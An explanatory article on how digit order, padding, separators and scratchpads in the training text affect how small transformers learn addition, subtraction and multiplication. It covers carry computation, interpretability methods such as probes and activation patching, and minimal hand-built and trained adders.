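# How digit order and output format change the arithmetic algorithms small transformers learn

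## What is an output format, and how can it affect what a model learns?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in current language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one, and it can learn arithmetic, like prose, from finished examples. To study how a network learns to add or multiply, researchers often train a small one from scratch on little besides written sums. They have to choose an output format, which is the order of the answer's digits in the training text, together with any padding, separators, markers or written steps. For example, the sum of 128 and 367 can appear as 495, as 594 (ones digit first), as 0495, or as 495 after a line or two of working.

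The choice of output format changes how many examples a small model needs to learn arithmetic and how well it handles numbers longer than those it trained on. It is harder to establish whether the format also changes the procedure inside the network, because training produces that procedure and researchers have to infer it afterwards.

### One token at a time

A transformer reads text as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. In work on small arithmetic models, each digit, plus sign and equals sign is usually one token. Most of these models are decoder-only, meaning that each position in the sequence can use information from positions to its left but not to its right. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a typical one, with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters. Given the text `128+367=`, such a network turns each token into a vector of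 numbers and passes the vectors through its layers, where a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The network then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This process, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is added to the text before the network runs again.

Training works on the same unit. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. For the plain format, the way people write numbers, the loss on the answer is

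$$-\log p(4 \mid 128{+}367{=}) \;-\; \log p(9 \mid 128{+}367{=}4) \;-\; \log p(5 \mid 128{+}367{=}49)$$

and for the reversed format it is

$$-\log p(5 \mid 128{+}367{=}) \;-\; \log p(9 \mid 128{+}367{=}5) \;-\; \log p(4 \mid 128{+}367{=}59).$$

During training, the model predicts each digit from the correct earlier digits, but at test time it relies on the earlier digits it produced itself, including any errors. Random guessing would get the whole three-digit answer right once in a thousand attempts in either format. The format only changes how the difficulty is spread over the three terms.

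The tens digit, 9, is 2+6 plus a carry of 1 from 8+7. In the plain format, the text ends in 4 when the model has to write the 9. That 4 doesn't show whether the ones column carried, so the forward pass has to work out the carry from 8 and 7 as well as add 2 and 6. In the reversed format, the text already contains the 5, which comes from the column that produced the carry. With a scratchpad, a set of intermediate steps that the model learns to write before its answer, the text can contain the carry itself, and the forward pass only has to copy it into a one-digit sum. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave the general reason why this should help. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot spend more computation on a harder problem before it answers, but it can write intermediate results into the text and refer back to them.

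In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested how much the output tokens matter by training four-layer transformers on three-digit sums, with the operands and answer all written lowest digit first. They varied the format of the operands and the answer separately, writing each number either as single digits or as one of a thousand whole-number tokens. Models with the same output format had similar training curves regardless of input format, and those that answered digit by digit learned faster and more reliably. The best checkpoints followed this pattern less closely. Accuracy reached 98.9% with digit inputs and whole-number outputs, and 98.6% with whole-number inputs and digit outputs. The internal measurements fit the pattern better. At the equals sign, a simple classifier could read only the first answer digit from models that answered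 digit by digit, but could largely read all three from models that had to produce them at once.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that models compute what they need for the current output token and are under no direct pressure to compute more. They add that the task can require more at a given step than the loss measures there. The loss on the first digit of a plain answer concerns only that digit, but the digit may depend on carries from columns whose own answer digits come later. When they repeated the experiment with the highest digit first, some of those later digits became partly readable in advance.

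### One sum in every format

In all the formats below, each digit is a token of its own.

| Format | The sum as training text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | `128+367=495` | Nothing: highest digit first |
| Reversed | `128+367=594` | Lowest answer digit first |
| Reversed, operands too | `821+763=594` | Lowest digit first throughout |
| Zero-padded | `128+367=0495` | Every answer has four digits |
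| Zero-padded and reversed | `128+367=5940` | Both of these at once |
| Separators | `1 2 8 + 3 6 7 = 4 9 5` | Spaces or underscores between digits |
| Position markers | `a1b2c8+a3b6c7=a4b9c5` | Digits of one column share a letter |
| Position markers, reversed | `a1b2c8+a3b6c7=c5b9a4` | The same, lowest answer digit first |
| Short scratchpad | `128+367: A->5, C->1; A->9, C->0; A->4, C->0; 495` | Each answer digit (A) and carry (C) come before the result |

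Several of these alter the operands along with the answer, and the meaning of "reversed format" varies between papers. Lee and colleagues reversed only the answer, while *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that reverses the operands too. Lee and colleagues also put a dollar sign at each end of their reversed examples, having found that it could replace zero-padding, but used none in the plain baseline. Their two formats therefore differ in slightly more than digit order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also includes answers with the digits in scrambled orders.

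Padding gives all numbers the same length, so a digit's place in the sequence determines its column. Spaces mainly make the tokenizer split a number into digits. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) put a space before every digit for this purpose in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*. They also tried adding extra spaces at random places to keep a model from relying on fixed positions. Position markers, called index hints in the literature, show directly which digits belong together.

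Markers do part of the work of the position encoding, which gives a transformer information about where each token is. An absolute encoding adds a separate vector for each position before the first layer. Relative encodings adjust the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them, and rotary encodings achieve something similar by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Randomized encodings draw position numbers from a range larger than any test will need and assign them in ascending order, so that high positions are not new at test time. A decoder-only model can work without a position encoding, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which lets the model learn some information about order. Absolute positions cause problems in addition when the numbers get longer. In `128+367`, the two highest digits are at positions 1 and 5. A model can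 learn that pairing and add three-digit numbers perfectly well, but in a four-digit sum the second number's highest digit moves to position 6.

Researchers were interested in the order of symbols before transformers existed. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, found that reversing the source sentences but not the target sentences raised a recurrent translation network's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. They could not fully explain the improvement, but suspected that reversal helped training by bringing the first source words close to the first target words, which created some short dependencies to start from. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, tested different ways of writing numbers with the pretrained model T5.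 With 1,000 training examples, it failed entirely at five-digit addition in ordinary notation, but came close to 100% on up to 15 digits when a power of ten followed each digit (`1 10e2 2 10e1 8 10e0` for 128). They also compared digit orders. To their surprise, a 220-million-parameter model trained on up to 50 digits scored 86% on 60-digit addition with plain answers and zero with reversed ones. Later that year, Nye and colleagues trained pretrained models to write out the steps of long addition. After training on up to eight digits, only the models with a scratchpad made any progress on nine and ten. Lee and colleagues then removed the influence of pretraining by training small models from scratch on plain, reversed and scratchpad versions of the same sums, and found that reversing the answer reduced the number of examples needed.

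### When has a model learned an algorithm?

An algorithm for addition has intermediate quantities, such as the carry, and rules for getting from one to the next, so correct answers alone don't show that a network has learned it. Researchers use three kinds of evidence to judge whether it has: accuracy and sample counts, behaviour on altered or longer inputs, and measurements inside the network.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure, usually as exact match, the share of test problems in which every digit of the answer is correct. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time, independently, would solve only about 60% of problems with 50-digit answers, so a model with a poor score may still have learned a nearly correct procedure. In the 100-digit sums of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, over 90% of the errors were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs that failed almost completely. A high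 score doesn't identify the procedure either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded transformers to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using six different procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. They generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 models reached at least 96% accuracy. Sample counts have a similar limit, because a format that needs fewer examples than another is easier to learn from, but both might still lead to the same procedure.

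Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is more informative. The standard test is length generalization, which means giving correct answers on numbers longer than any in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) treat it as an indication that a model has found the right algorithm, since the school method works at any length. But they call their theory of when it happens phenomenological, meaning that it is intended to predict which tasks will generalize, not to describe the weights. Lee and colleagues saw little length generalization, and concluded that their models had learned something closer to a mapping limited to the trained lengths than to a flexible algorithm.

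Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so a model that uses a shortcut can pass on them and still fail on 381+619=1000, where the carry runs through every column. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that a model added the columns incorrectly. Nogueira and colleagues trained a T5 model on up to 30 digits, with powers of ten as markers, and gave it 60-digit problems. In one example it wrote the first 23 markers correctly, from 10e60 down to 10e38, and then jumped to 10e27. A model could make this kind of mistake in tracking position while adding each column correctly.

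To find out which procedure a model uses, researchers have to look inside the network. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some quantity, such as a carry, from the network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. The classifier in the tokenization experiment above was a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but the network may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for the probe to read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, likewise warn that researchers should consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

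Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts, the method takes two prompts and three forward passes. For example, the prompts could be `128+367=4`, where the next digit is 9, and `122+367=4`, where it is 8 because 2+7 carries nothing. Researchers run both prompts, then run the second again with one of its activations replaced by the corresponding activation from the first. If the model now writes 9, the new activation may have transferred the carry itself, or it may have transferred the digit 8, from which later layers recomputed the carry. Researchers can check by keeping the swap in place while the model writes the lowest digit, which should stay 9 if only the carry was transferred and become 5 if the 8 was. In practice, they repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

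Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a definition on interventions of this sort. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the one into interventions on the other. Roughly, the network implements the algorithm if

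$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers. Forcing the carry out of the lowest column to 1 in 122+367 turns the answer of the school method from 489 into 499, and forcing the corresponding activation in the network should do the same. Trained networks often meet this standard only in part. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, regard partial fits as typical, and describe a single network by several simple algorithms, with the input determining which one applies.

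It is also debatable when two networks share an algorithm. The best-known case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that similar networks trained on this task learn qualitatively different procedures, and that changing the network's width or attention strength can cause a sharp switch between them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined both types of network and found that, despite their low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Much of this disagreement is about how detailed a comparison of algorithms should be, and the same difficulty arises for any claim that plain and reversed answers lead to different algorithms.

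## What must be computed when the highest digit comes first, and when the lowest does?

In 444+555=999, all three columns sum to 9. Raising the last digit of the first number by one gives 445+555=1000, which changes every digit of the answer. In the plain format, whether the first digit is 9 or 1 depends on the lowest column, but a model has to produce that digit before it has written anything for that column. In the reversed format, it starts with the lowest column and only has to compute 4+5 or 5+5.

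Lee and colleagues expressed the difference in two lemmas. The first is that any algorithm that outputs the digits of a sum from highest to lowest needs access to all the digits of both operands from the first output digit onward. The second is that an algorithm can output the digits from lowest to highest using only the two operand digits in the current column and the carry from the column below. They took this to mean that a model trained on plain answers has to learn a global algorithm, more complicated than the school method, while reversed answers let it learn a simpler, local function of three inputs.

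The lemmas support a weaker conclusion than this. When a transformer reaches the equals sign, all the operand digits are already in its context, whatever the output format, so the access that the first lemma requires takes no extra work. The first lemma also describes the worst case. For every operand digit there is some sum in which changing it changes the first digit of the answer, but usually it doesn't. For example, no change to the ones digits of 128+367 could alter the 4 in 495. The second lemma only establishes that a local algorithm exists, and a model trained on reversed answers may still learn a different one. It also treats the carry as an input, but a reversed answer doesn't contain carries, so the model has to recover them.

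### Recovering the carry from a written digit

Number the columns from 0, starting at the lowest. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the two operand digits in column $i$, $c_i$ the carry into that column, and $z_i$ its answer digit. Nothing enters the lowest column, so $c_0=0$. The school method is then

$$z_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i + c_i \ge 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

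If the operand digits sum to 10 or more, the column passes on a carry whether or not it receives one. If they sum to 8 or less, it never does, because an incoming carry can raise the total only to 9. A sum of exactly 9 leaves the question open, but the answer digit settles it. A 9 there means that no carry came in and none goes out, and a 0 means that one came in and one goes out. So

$$c_{i+1} = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s_i \ge 10, \ \text{ or } \ s_i = 9 \text{ and } z_i = 0.$$

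In the reversed format, $z_i$ is already in the text when the model has to write $z_{i+1}$. The next digit therefore depends on at most five visible digits, two in the current column and three in the previous column, so the model doesn't need a running record of the carry besides the text. In 381+619, it first writes 0 for 1+9. The next column sums to 9 and receives a carry, so it writes 0 again. A 0 under a column that sums to 9 shows that the third column also receives a carry, so the model doesn't have to go back to the 1 and the 9 where the chain began.

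A shorter test gives the same result on every correct sum. A column passes on a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its operand digits. The two tests can give different results after a mistake. If a model wrongly writes 3 for a column containing 2 and 3, the first test gives no carry because 5 is below 9, while the second gives a carry because 3 is below 5. Models with identical correct answers could therefore be computing different things, even for this simple local rule.

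### Looking ahead for the carry

In the plain format, the model has to get the carry from the operands. To find the carry into a column, go down from it, passing over every column whose digits sum to 9, and stop at the first one whose digits do not. The carry is 1 if that column sums to 10 or more, and 0 if it sums to 8 or less. It is also 0 if there is no such column. In symbols,

$$c_i = 1 \quad\text{exactly when, for some } j<i,\quad s_j \ge 10 \ \text{ and } \ s_m = 9 \ \text{ for all } j<m<i.$$

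To find the leading digit of 445+555, the search moves right past two columns that sum to 9 and stops at the units column, which sums to 10, so the carry is 1. In 444+555, all three columns sum to 9, so the search reaches the end without finding a carry and there is no fourth digit.

The digits already written also help when the highest digit comes first. If a carry enters the bottom of an unbroken run of columns that sum to 9, every answer digit in the run is 0; otherwise, every one is 9. The digit just above the run already reflects whether a carry entered. In 427+375=802, the model has to look past the tens column, which sums to 9, to see that the hundreds digit is 8 and not 7. Once the 8 is written, the model can infer from it that the tens column passed on a carry, so the tens digit must be 0. The model therefore has to look past a run only when it writes the digit just above it.

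### How often the long search matters

Suppose each operand digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Of the 100 possible pairs in a column, 45 sum to more than 9, 10 to exactly 9 and 45 to less. The search therefore ends at the first lower column 90% of the time, and the chance that it goes past $k$ columns is $10^{-k}$, as long as that many columns remain. The lowest column decides the final carry in a ten-digit sum only if the nine columns above it all sum to 9, which happens on average once in a billion sums.

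A model could therefore do quite well with a truncated rule that checks only a few lower columns and assumes no carry if each sums to 9. A rule that checks $k$ columns fails whenever a column that sums to 10 or more lies directly below $k$ consecutive columns that each sum to 9. For random ten-digit sums, the rule's exact match is as follows.

| Lower columns the rule looks at | Ten-digit sums entirely correct |
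|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 64.9% |
| 2 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 99.97% |

Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, proposed a design of this sort, which weights the current column and the two below it by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Liu expected it to be right 99.5% of the time, but that is the accuracy for a single digit. The design gets a digit wrong when the two lower columns each sum to 9 and a carry reaches them from below. The columns both sum to 9 once in a hundred times, and a carry arrives in about half of those cases. The error can occur at eight places in a ten-digit sum, so the accuracy for whole answers is 96.4%, as shown in the table.

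Long carry chains may not be the main obstacle in the plain format. By the same arithmetic, a rule that uses only the current column and the next lower one gets 91% of random sums of numbers up to 999 right. The plain model of Lee and colleagues levelled off at slightly over 85% on three-digit addition, even with 10,000 training examples, while the same network reached almost 100% with reversed answers. Since the plain model did worse than a rule that ignores longer carry chains, it must have had trouble with something simpler, perhaps combining the current column and its neighbour in one step.

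However, a model can't learn to look past a chain of five columns that each sum to 9 if its training examples hardly ever contain one. The local rule for reversed answers also has a tricky case, a column that sums to 9 with a 0 written under it. But this occurs in about one column in twenty, however long the chain is, so ordinary training data contains plenty of examples.

### Lookahead in a single forward pass

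Although lookahead can be described as a search, it need not take one step per column. If it did, a network with a fixed number of layers could not do it for long numbers. Chip designers face the same problem, because a circuit that waits for each carry in turn is slow. *The adder at the heart of Intel's 8087 floating-point chip* (Shirriff, 2026) explains how a 1980 processor shortened the wait in its 69-bit adder. The adder handled the bits in blocks of four, with fast circuitry inside each block, so the carry had to pass from block to block rather than from bit to bit.

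A complete carry-lookahead removes the waiting. A circuit can determine for all columns at once whether each one produces a carry, passes one on or stops one. By the formula for $c_i$ above, a carry reaches column $i$ if some lower column produces one and every column between them sums to 9, and the circuit can check all the candidate columns at once. A transformer could do this in two stages. First, attention brings together the two operand digits of each column, and the network classifies their sum as below 9, equal to 9 or above 9. Then the position about to produce a digit attends to the nearest lower column whose sum is not 9 and copies its class. The number of stages doesn't grow with the length of the numbers, but attention must be precise enough to pick out the nearest such column among many.

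Carries can also be computed numerically, without classifying anything. A carry enters column $i$ exactly when the parts of the two operands below that column add up to at least $10^i$. Attention computes weighted averages, so it can evaluate those parts directly if its weights fall by a factor of ten from each digit to the next. This again requires precision, since each extra digit needs another decimal place in the activations.

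So a transformer of fixed depth can represent plain addition, at least up to lengths that its precision allows. The remaining question is which solutions it learns in training. Some trained models do learn parallel ones. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyzed a trained one-layer model and found that it split addition into parallel streams for the different digits, but that its loss stayed high on one rare kind of sum.

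### The smallest adders

A contest called AdderBoard has produced working examples of several of these methods. In early 2026, Papailiopoulos, one of the co-authors of the lemmas, asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest possible transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the problem to everyone, with one leaderboard for trained networks and another for networks whose weights are set by hand. Entries must contain self-attention and produce the answer one token at a time, using decoding code that isn't specific to addition. Entrants may reverse the digits or add delimiters. In *About the Addition Competition*, the investment firm Paradigm describes a similar contest of its own and gives an example that uses the plain digit order with zero-padding.

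To qualify for AdderBoard, a network must get 99% of 10,000 random sums right. By the calculation above, a rule that uses three lower columns would pass, and one that uses five would make only 0.2 errors on average across the test. The verification script therefore adds ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains. Only a perfect score of 10,010 is much evidence that an adder can handle these cases.

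*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-built adder that writes the highest digit first and uses the numerical method. It pads the operands to ten digits and the answer to eleven. The attention weights fall with distance to supply the powers of ten, and the network uses them to add the operands and subtract the answer digits already written. The remainder is the part of the sum still to be written. The network compares it with each candidate digit plus a half, multiplied by the current power of ten, and picks the closest, which is equivalent to rounding down.

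For 128+367, the remainder starts at 495, or 4.95 hundreds. This is closer to 4.5 than to 5.5, so the first digit is 4. That leaves 95, which gives 9 as the second digit. The remaining 5 lies exactly halfway between 4.5 and 5.5, so the last digit needs a small correction to come out as 5. None of these steps computes a carry, so a researcher who looked for a separate carry variable inside the network could find none, even though the network adds correctly.

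The adder has 36 parameters and needs double precision, because 32-bit floats hold only about seven decimal digits and the sum can have eleven. Its designer doubted that training could find such a solution, partly because the very large output scores would probably make training unstable. He also noted that the Codex entry reversed the digits, which he thought made sense for the carry logic but was less clean.

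*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes the smallest trained adder with a known digit order. The adder has 57 parameters, reads the operands and writes the answer lowest digit first, and got all 10,010 test sums right. The table compares it with some of the other leaderboard entries as of April 2026.

| Adder | Weights | Parameters | Answer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the hand-coded leaderboard (lokimorty) | Set by hand | 10 | Leaderboard gives none |
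| *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* | Set by hand | 36 | Highest digit first |
| Zarechnev | Trained | 57 | Lowest digit first |
| Best on the trained leaderboard (tbukic) | Trained | 62 | Leaderboard gives none |
| JackCai1206 | Trained | 234 | Lowest digit first |
| Codex | Trained | 1,644 | Lowest digit first |

In October 2026, Ganesan reported in *Infinity Machine* that an AI research agent had lowered the record further, building a five-parameter adder with a perfect score for about four dollars of model usage. The best earlier figures were 10 parameters by a strict count and 6 by a disputed one.

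These parameter counts are a poor guide to which digit order is easier. By its designer's count, the 36-parameter adder has 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counts, and about 12 under more generous conventions. He later posted a nine-parameter version that he admits pushes the rules. The contest also didn't compare the orders under equal conditions. All three trained adders in the table with a known order use reversed answers, but that may reflect what their makers expected to work. The contest does show that very small transformers can add in either order.

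Trained adders can need more parameters than hand-built ones. Zarechnev compared a trained model's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in hand-built adders and put the gap at a factor of 1.43. Against the ten-parameter entry, the factor is nearly six. Training was difficult partly because random data contains few long carry chains. Zarechnev made 80% of the early training examples carry-heavy sums, then reduced that share to zero on a fixed schedule. A 74-parameter version then learned addition from all three random starting points. Earlier runs at nearly the same size, with fewer carry-heavy sums and a different schedule, had succeeded only about one time in ten.

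It's less clear how the trained adder handles carries. At one point the write-up argues that the network must look ahead in the operands because the earlier answer digits don't exist yet when they are needed. This is a mistake for reversed answers, because the lower answer digits are already in the text. Elsewhere, Zarechnev reports that the network began passing carries through its written digits once it had to reuse the same weights for several purposes. If that is right, two closely related networks learned different carry mechanisms from the same output format, so the format alone did not determine the procedure. The benefit of extra carry-heavy sums also fits lookahead somewhat better than the local rule, which should not need the extra examples.

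### Other calculations with an easy and a hard order

Addition is a mild case of a more general effect. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, designed six tasks in which each value depends on the one before it. In the simplest, the ReLU task, the input is a list of integers $x_1,\dots,x_L$ and the target is

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = \max(x_i + y_{i-1},\, 0) \quad \text{for } i \ge 2.$$

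With 20 values, a transformer that wrote $y_1$ first got the whole sequence right in 99.6% of tests. When it had to write $y_{20}$ first, it managed 5.6%. On the other five tasks, which include squares and cubes with a remainder taken at each step, the scores were 100% in the natural order and between 0.1% and 9.4% in the opposite one. (For these tasks the backward order is the hard one. In addition the natural order of calculation runs from the lowest digit up, so it is the reversed format that follows it.)

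Sato and colleagues explain the failures by a loss of locality. In the natural order, computing $y_i$ requires only $x_i$ and the value just written. In the reverse order, the model can't generally recover $y_{i-1}$ from $y_i$, because many different values could have produced a result of 0, so it must work through the whole chain from the input. Again, this doesn't make the answer impossible to represent in one pass. The last value of the ReLU task is roughly the largest sum of any run of consecutive inputs ending at the last one, or 0 if all those sums are negative. But training almost never produced a network that could output this value along with the rest of the sequence.

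The plain format has a much less drastic effect on three-digit addition, and sequence length is probably only one reason. A carry holds very little information, and in nine columns out of ten the incoming carry doesn't affect the outgoing one. In the ReLU task, a value is passed on in full until the total drops to zero or below, so the first value in the backward order can depend on many inputs.

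People chose the reversed format for arithmetic because they knew how carries work. Sato and colleagues wanted a method that could find a good order without such knowledge. Their method, loss profiling, relies on the observation that the loss falls sooner for orders that are easy to learn. They rewrite the same training examples in each candidate order and train one small transformer on the mixture for one or two epochs (800 to 1,600 steps). Then they measure the validation loss separately for each order and select for the lowest loss. A single run can compare about 10,000 orders.

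That is still far too few for long sequences, as 13 items already have over six billion possible orders. The full search therefore works in two stages. The first cuts the sequence into a few blocks, tries different arrangements of them, keeps the best candidates and repeats with more blocks. The second rearranges the items within blocks. Starting from random candidates, the search found the natural order for 13 values on the ReLU task and for 10 values on two other tasks. It reached 40 values on the ReLU task only when the starting candidates already had most neighbouring items in the right order, so at that length it still partly relied on the prior knowledge it was meant to replace.

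They then tried the search on multiplication, where the model must handle carries and the column sums are also harder to compute. For products of up to ten digits, the search started from random candidates and found the reversed order. A larger model trained on that order solved 100% of the test problems, against 72.9% with the highest digit first. For twelve-digit products the search missed the reversed order, and the order it chose scored 51.4%, no better than putting the highest digit first. For twenty-digit products it started from more structured candidates and found the reversed order again, which scored 98.2% against 9.7%. Sato and colleagues think the search fails when the task is so hard that even the best order shows no early advantage, because loss profiling can only detect an order that helps from the start.

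Their last experiments suggest that locality is an incomplete explanation. They used systems of several variables, where each new value depends on values from one or two time steps earlier. The values in such a system can be written in many orders that place each one after those it depends on. On a four-variable version of the ReLU task, scores for four of these orders ranged from 63% to 100%. On a system with multiplication and remainders, the score was 100% for two of the four orders and zero for the other two. A model can therefore fail to learn an order even when every value it needs appears earlier in the text.

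## How much does reversing the answer help a small model learn addition?

The best-known evidence for reversing the answer comes from Lee and colleagues, whose models scored about 85% on sums of numbers up to 999 in the plain format and almost 100% in the reversed one. The reversed model could hardly add with 1,000 training examples but was almost perfect with 4,000. However, much of the gap between the formats comes from the dollar signs that only the reversed examples had.

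### The experiment with three-digit sums

Lee and colleagues cut the training text, a long run of sums, into windows of 256 characters that could start anywhere, even in the middle of a sum. Their network, NanoGPT, trained on 256 windows at a time for 5,000 steps. A plain example is about 13 characters long, so with 10,000 examples the network trained on each one roughly 2,500 times. Too little repetition is therefore unlikely to explain its errors.

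The test consisted of 10,000 other random sums. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.8, so they sometimes wrote a digit other than the most probable one. This causes more errors when a model is less certain, so it may have widened the gap slightly.

Lee and colleagues did not choose the training examples at random, because only one random pair in 10,000 consists of two one-digit numbers, and only about 14% of random three-digit sums carry in every column. They included all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, split equally among sums with zero, one, two and three carries. In a separate test on zero-padded plain sums, balancing the carries raised overall accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.3%. It helped more with the rarer cases, raising accuracy from 95.0% to 98.2% on sums with three carries and from 96.2% to 99.7% on two-digit sums.

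### The effect of dollar signs and padding

An appendix gives results for plain examples that also have dollar signs. The table adds the reversed score from the paper's ICLR 2024 version. All the models had 10,000 training examples.

| Format | Test sums entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Plain | 88.17% |
| Plain, zero-padded | 97.74% |
| Plain, dollar sign at each end | 97.76% |
| Reversed, dollar sign at each end | 99.87% |

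By these figures, the dollar signs account for about 80% of the difference between the first row and the last. However, reversal reduces the error rate by a larger proportion. The dollar signs cut it from 11.8% to 2.2%, and reversal then cuts it to about 0.1%.

The plain baseline is uncertain. The first version of the paper reports 87.18% in one table and 88.17% in another, while the ICLR version reports an average of 92.65%, with a spread of 2.5 points. With that average as the baseline, the dollar signs account for about 70% of the gap. The padded score is also identical to the score for random data in the sampling test, so the model trained with padding may not have used the balanced set.

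Lee and colleagues compared the plain and reversed formats, with and without dollar signs, on training sets of different sizes, using both NanoGPT and an 85-million-parameter GPT-2. The dollar signs helped both formats, but the plain format still needed more examples than the reversed one.

The ICLR version also gives scores by operand length. Each cell below lists the score for the plain format without dollar signs, then the score for the reversed format with them.

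| First operand | One-digit second operand | Two-digit second operand | Three-digit second operand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 72.8% / 100% | 42.2% / 99.8% | 77.0% / 99.0% |
| Two digits | 27.8% / 96.4% | 60.0% / 100% | 91.4% / 100% |
| Three digits | 38.6% / 94.0% | 61.2% / 99.4% | 97.0% / 100% |

Only 19% of random pairs include a number with fewer than three digits, but these pairs produce about two thirds of the plain model's errors when its scores are weighted by how often each combination of lengths occurs. On two three-digit numbers, the plain model was right 97% of the time, so it must sometimes have used digits beyond the next lower column to work out the carry. The overall score of 85% is therefore misleading, because most of the plain model's difficulty was with numbers of unequal or unusual length, and less was with carries.

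Swapping the operands gives evidence for the same conclusion. The sums a+b and b+a have the same digits in each column and the same carries, but the plain model got exactly one of the two right in 1,036 of 9,900 pairs, and both wrong in only 164. Random sampling of the answers may explain some of the 1,036 mismatches.

Padding should help with this problem because it puts the first answer digit in the same column every time. Reversal does this too, since the first digit is then always the ones digit.

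It's less clear why dollar signs work as well as padding, since they don't line up any digits. They may help by marking where a sum starts. A training window that begins partway through 128+367 can open with `28+367=495`, so when a plain model gets `28+367=` at the start of a window, nothing in the input shows whether the first number is complete. But this should cause errors mainly when the first operand is short, and the plain model did worse when the second operand was short.

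### Longer numbers and subtraction

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with numbers of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits, using up to 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 training examples respectively. The plain format needed more examples as the numbers got longer, while the reversed format needed roughly the same number throughout. We would expect this if the reversed model learns a rule for one column and the plain model has to account for more columns as the numbers grow.

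The longer sums also mixed many more operand lengths. Every combination of lengths except one-digit plus one-digit had an equal share of the examples, and with up to ten digits there are 54 such combinations. If the plain format lacked dollar signs and padding, as in the main experiment, the growing gap may partly reflect the same trouble with unequal lengths.

They found a similar pattern when they took a model that could already add numbers of one length and trained it on numbers one digit longer, mixed with shorter ones. The reversed model needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length. The plain model needed many more, and the number grew with the length. In another test, they took models trained on three-digit sums and trained them further on four-digit sums alone. The plain model completely forgot how to add shorter numbers, while the reversed model kept some of its ability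 with one and two digits. But they had chosen a separate learning rate for each format, and the plain model's was 20 times higher, which by itself makes forgetting more likely.

Reversal also helped with subtraction. With 10,000 examples of numbers up to 999, the plain model scored 80.5% and the reversed model 99.6%. Reversal has a second advantage here because it moves the minus sign of a negative answer to the end, whereas a plain model has to determine which operand is larger before it writes anything.

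### Why does addition appear so suddenly?

The reversed model's jump between 1,000 and 4,000 examples reminded Lee and colleagues of a known problem called matrix completion. Imagine a table of all sums of two numbers from 1 to $n$, with $M_{ij} = i + j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The training examples reveal some of the entries, and the learner has to fill in the rest. The table has a very simple structure,

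$$M = N\mathbf{1}^T + \mathbf{1}N^T,$$

where $N$ is the column of numbers from 1 to $n$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This makes it a matrix of rank 2, and a small share of its entries determines the rest.

For example, suppose the known entries include 12+34=46, 12+50=62 and 20+34=54. These are three corners of a rectangle in the addition table, so the fourth corner, 20+50, must be 62+54−46=70. Repeating this step can fill the whole table if the known entries connect all the rows and columns. The algorithm in the paper's appendix multiplies and divides instead of adding and subtracting, which would make 20+50 about 72.8, but it fills the same cells. The chance of filling the whole table rises sharply once the number of known entries is on the order of $n$.

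For numbers of up to two digits, the addition table is an $n \times n$ matrix with $n = 100$. Lee and colleagues gave NanoGPT and a matrix completion algorithm the same random entries from this table, and both began to add almost perfectly at about 1,500 examples.

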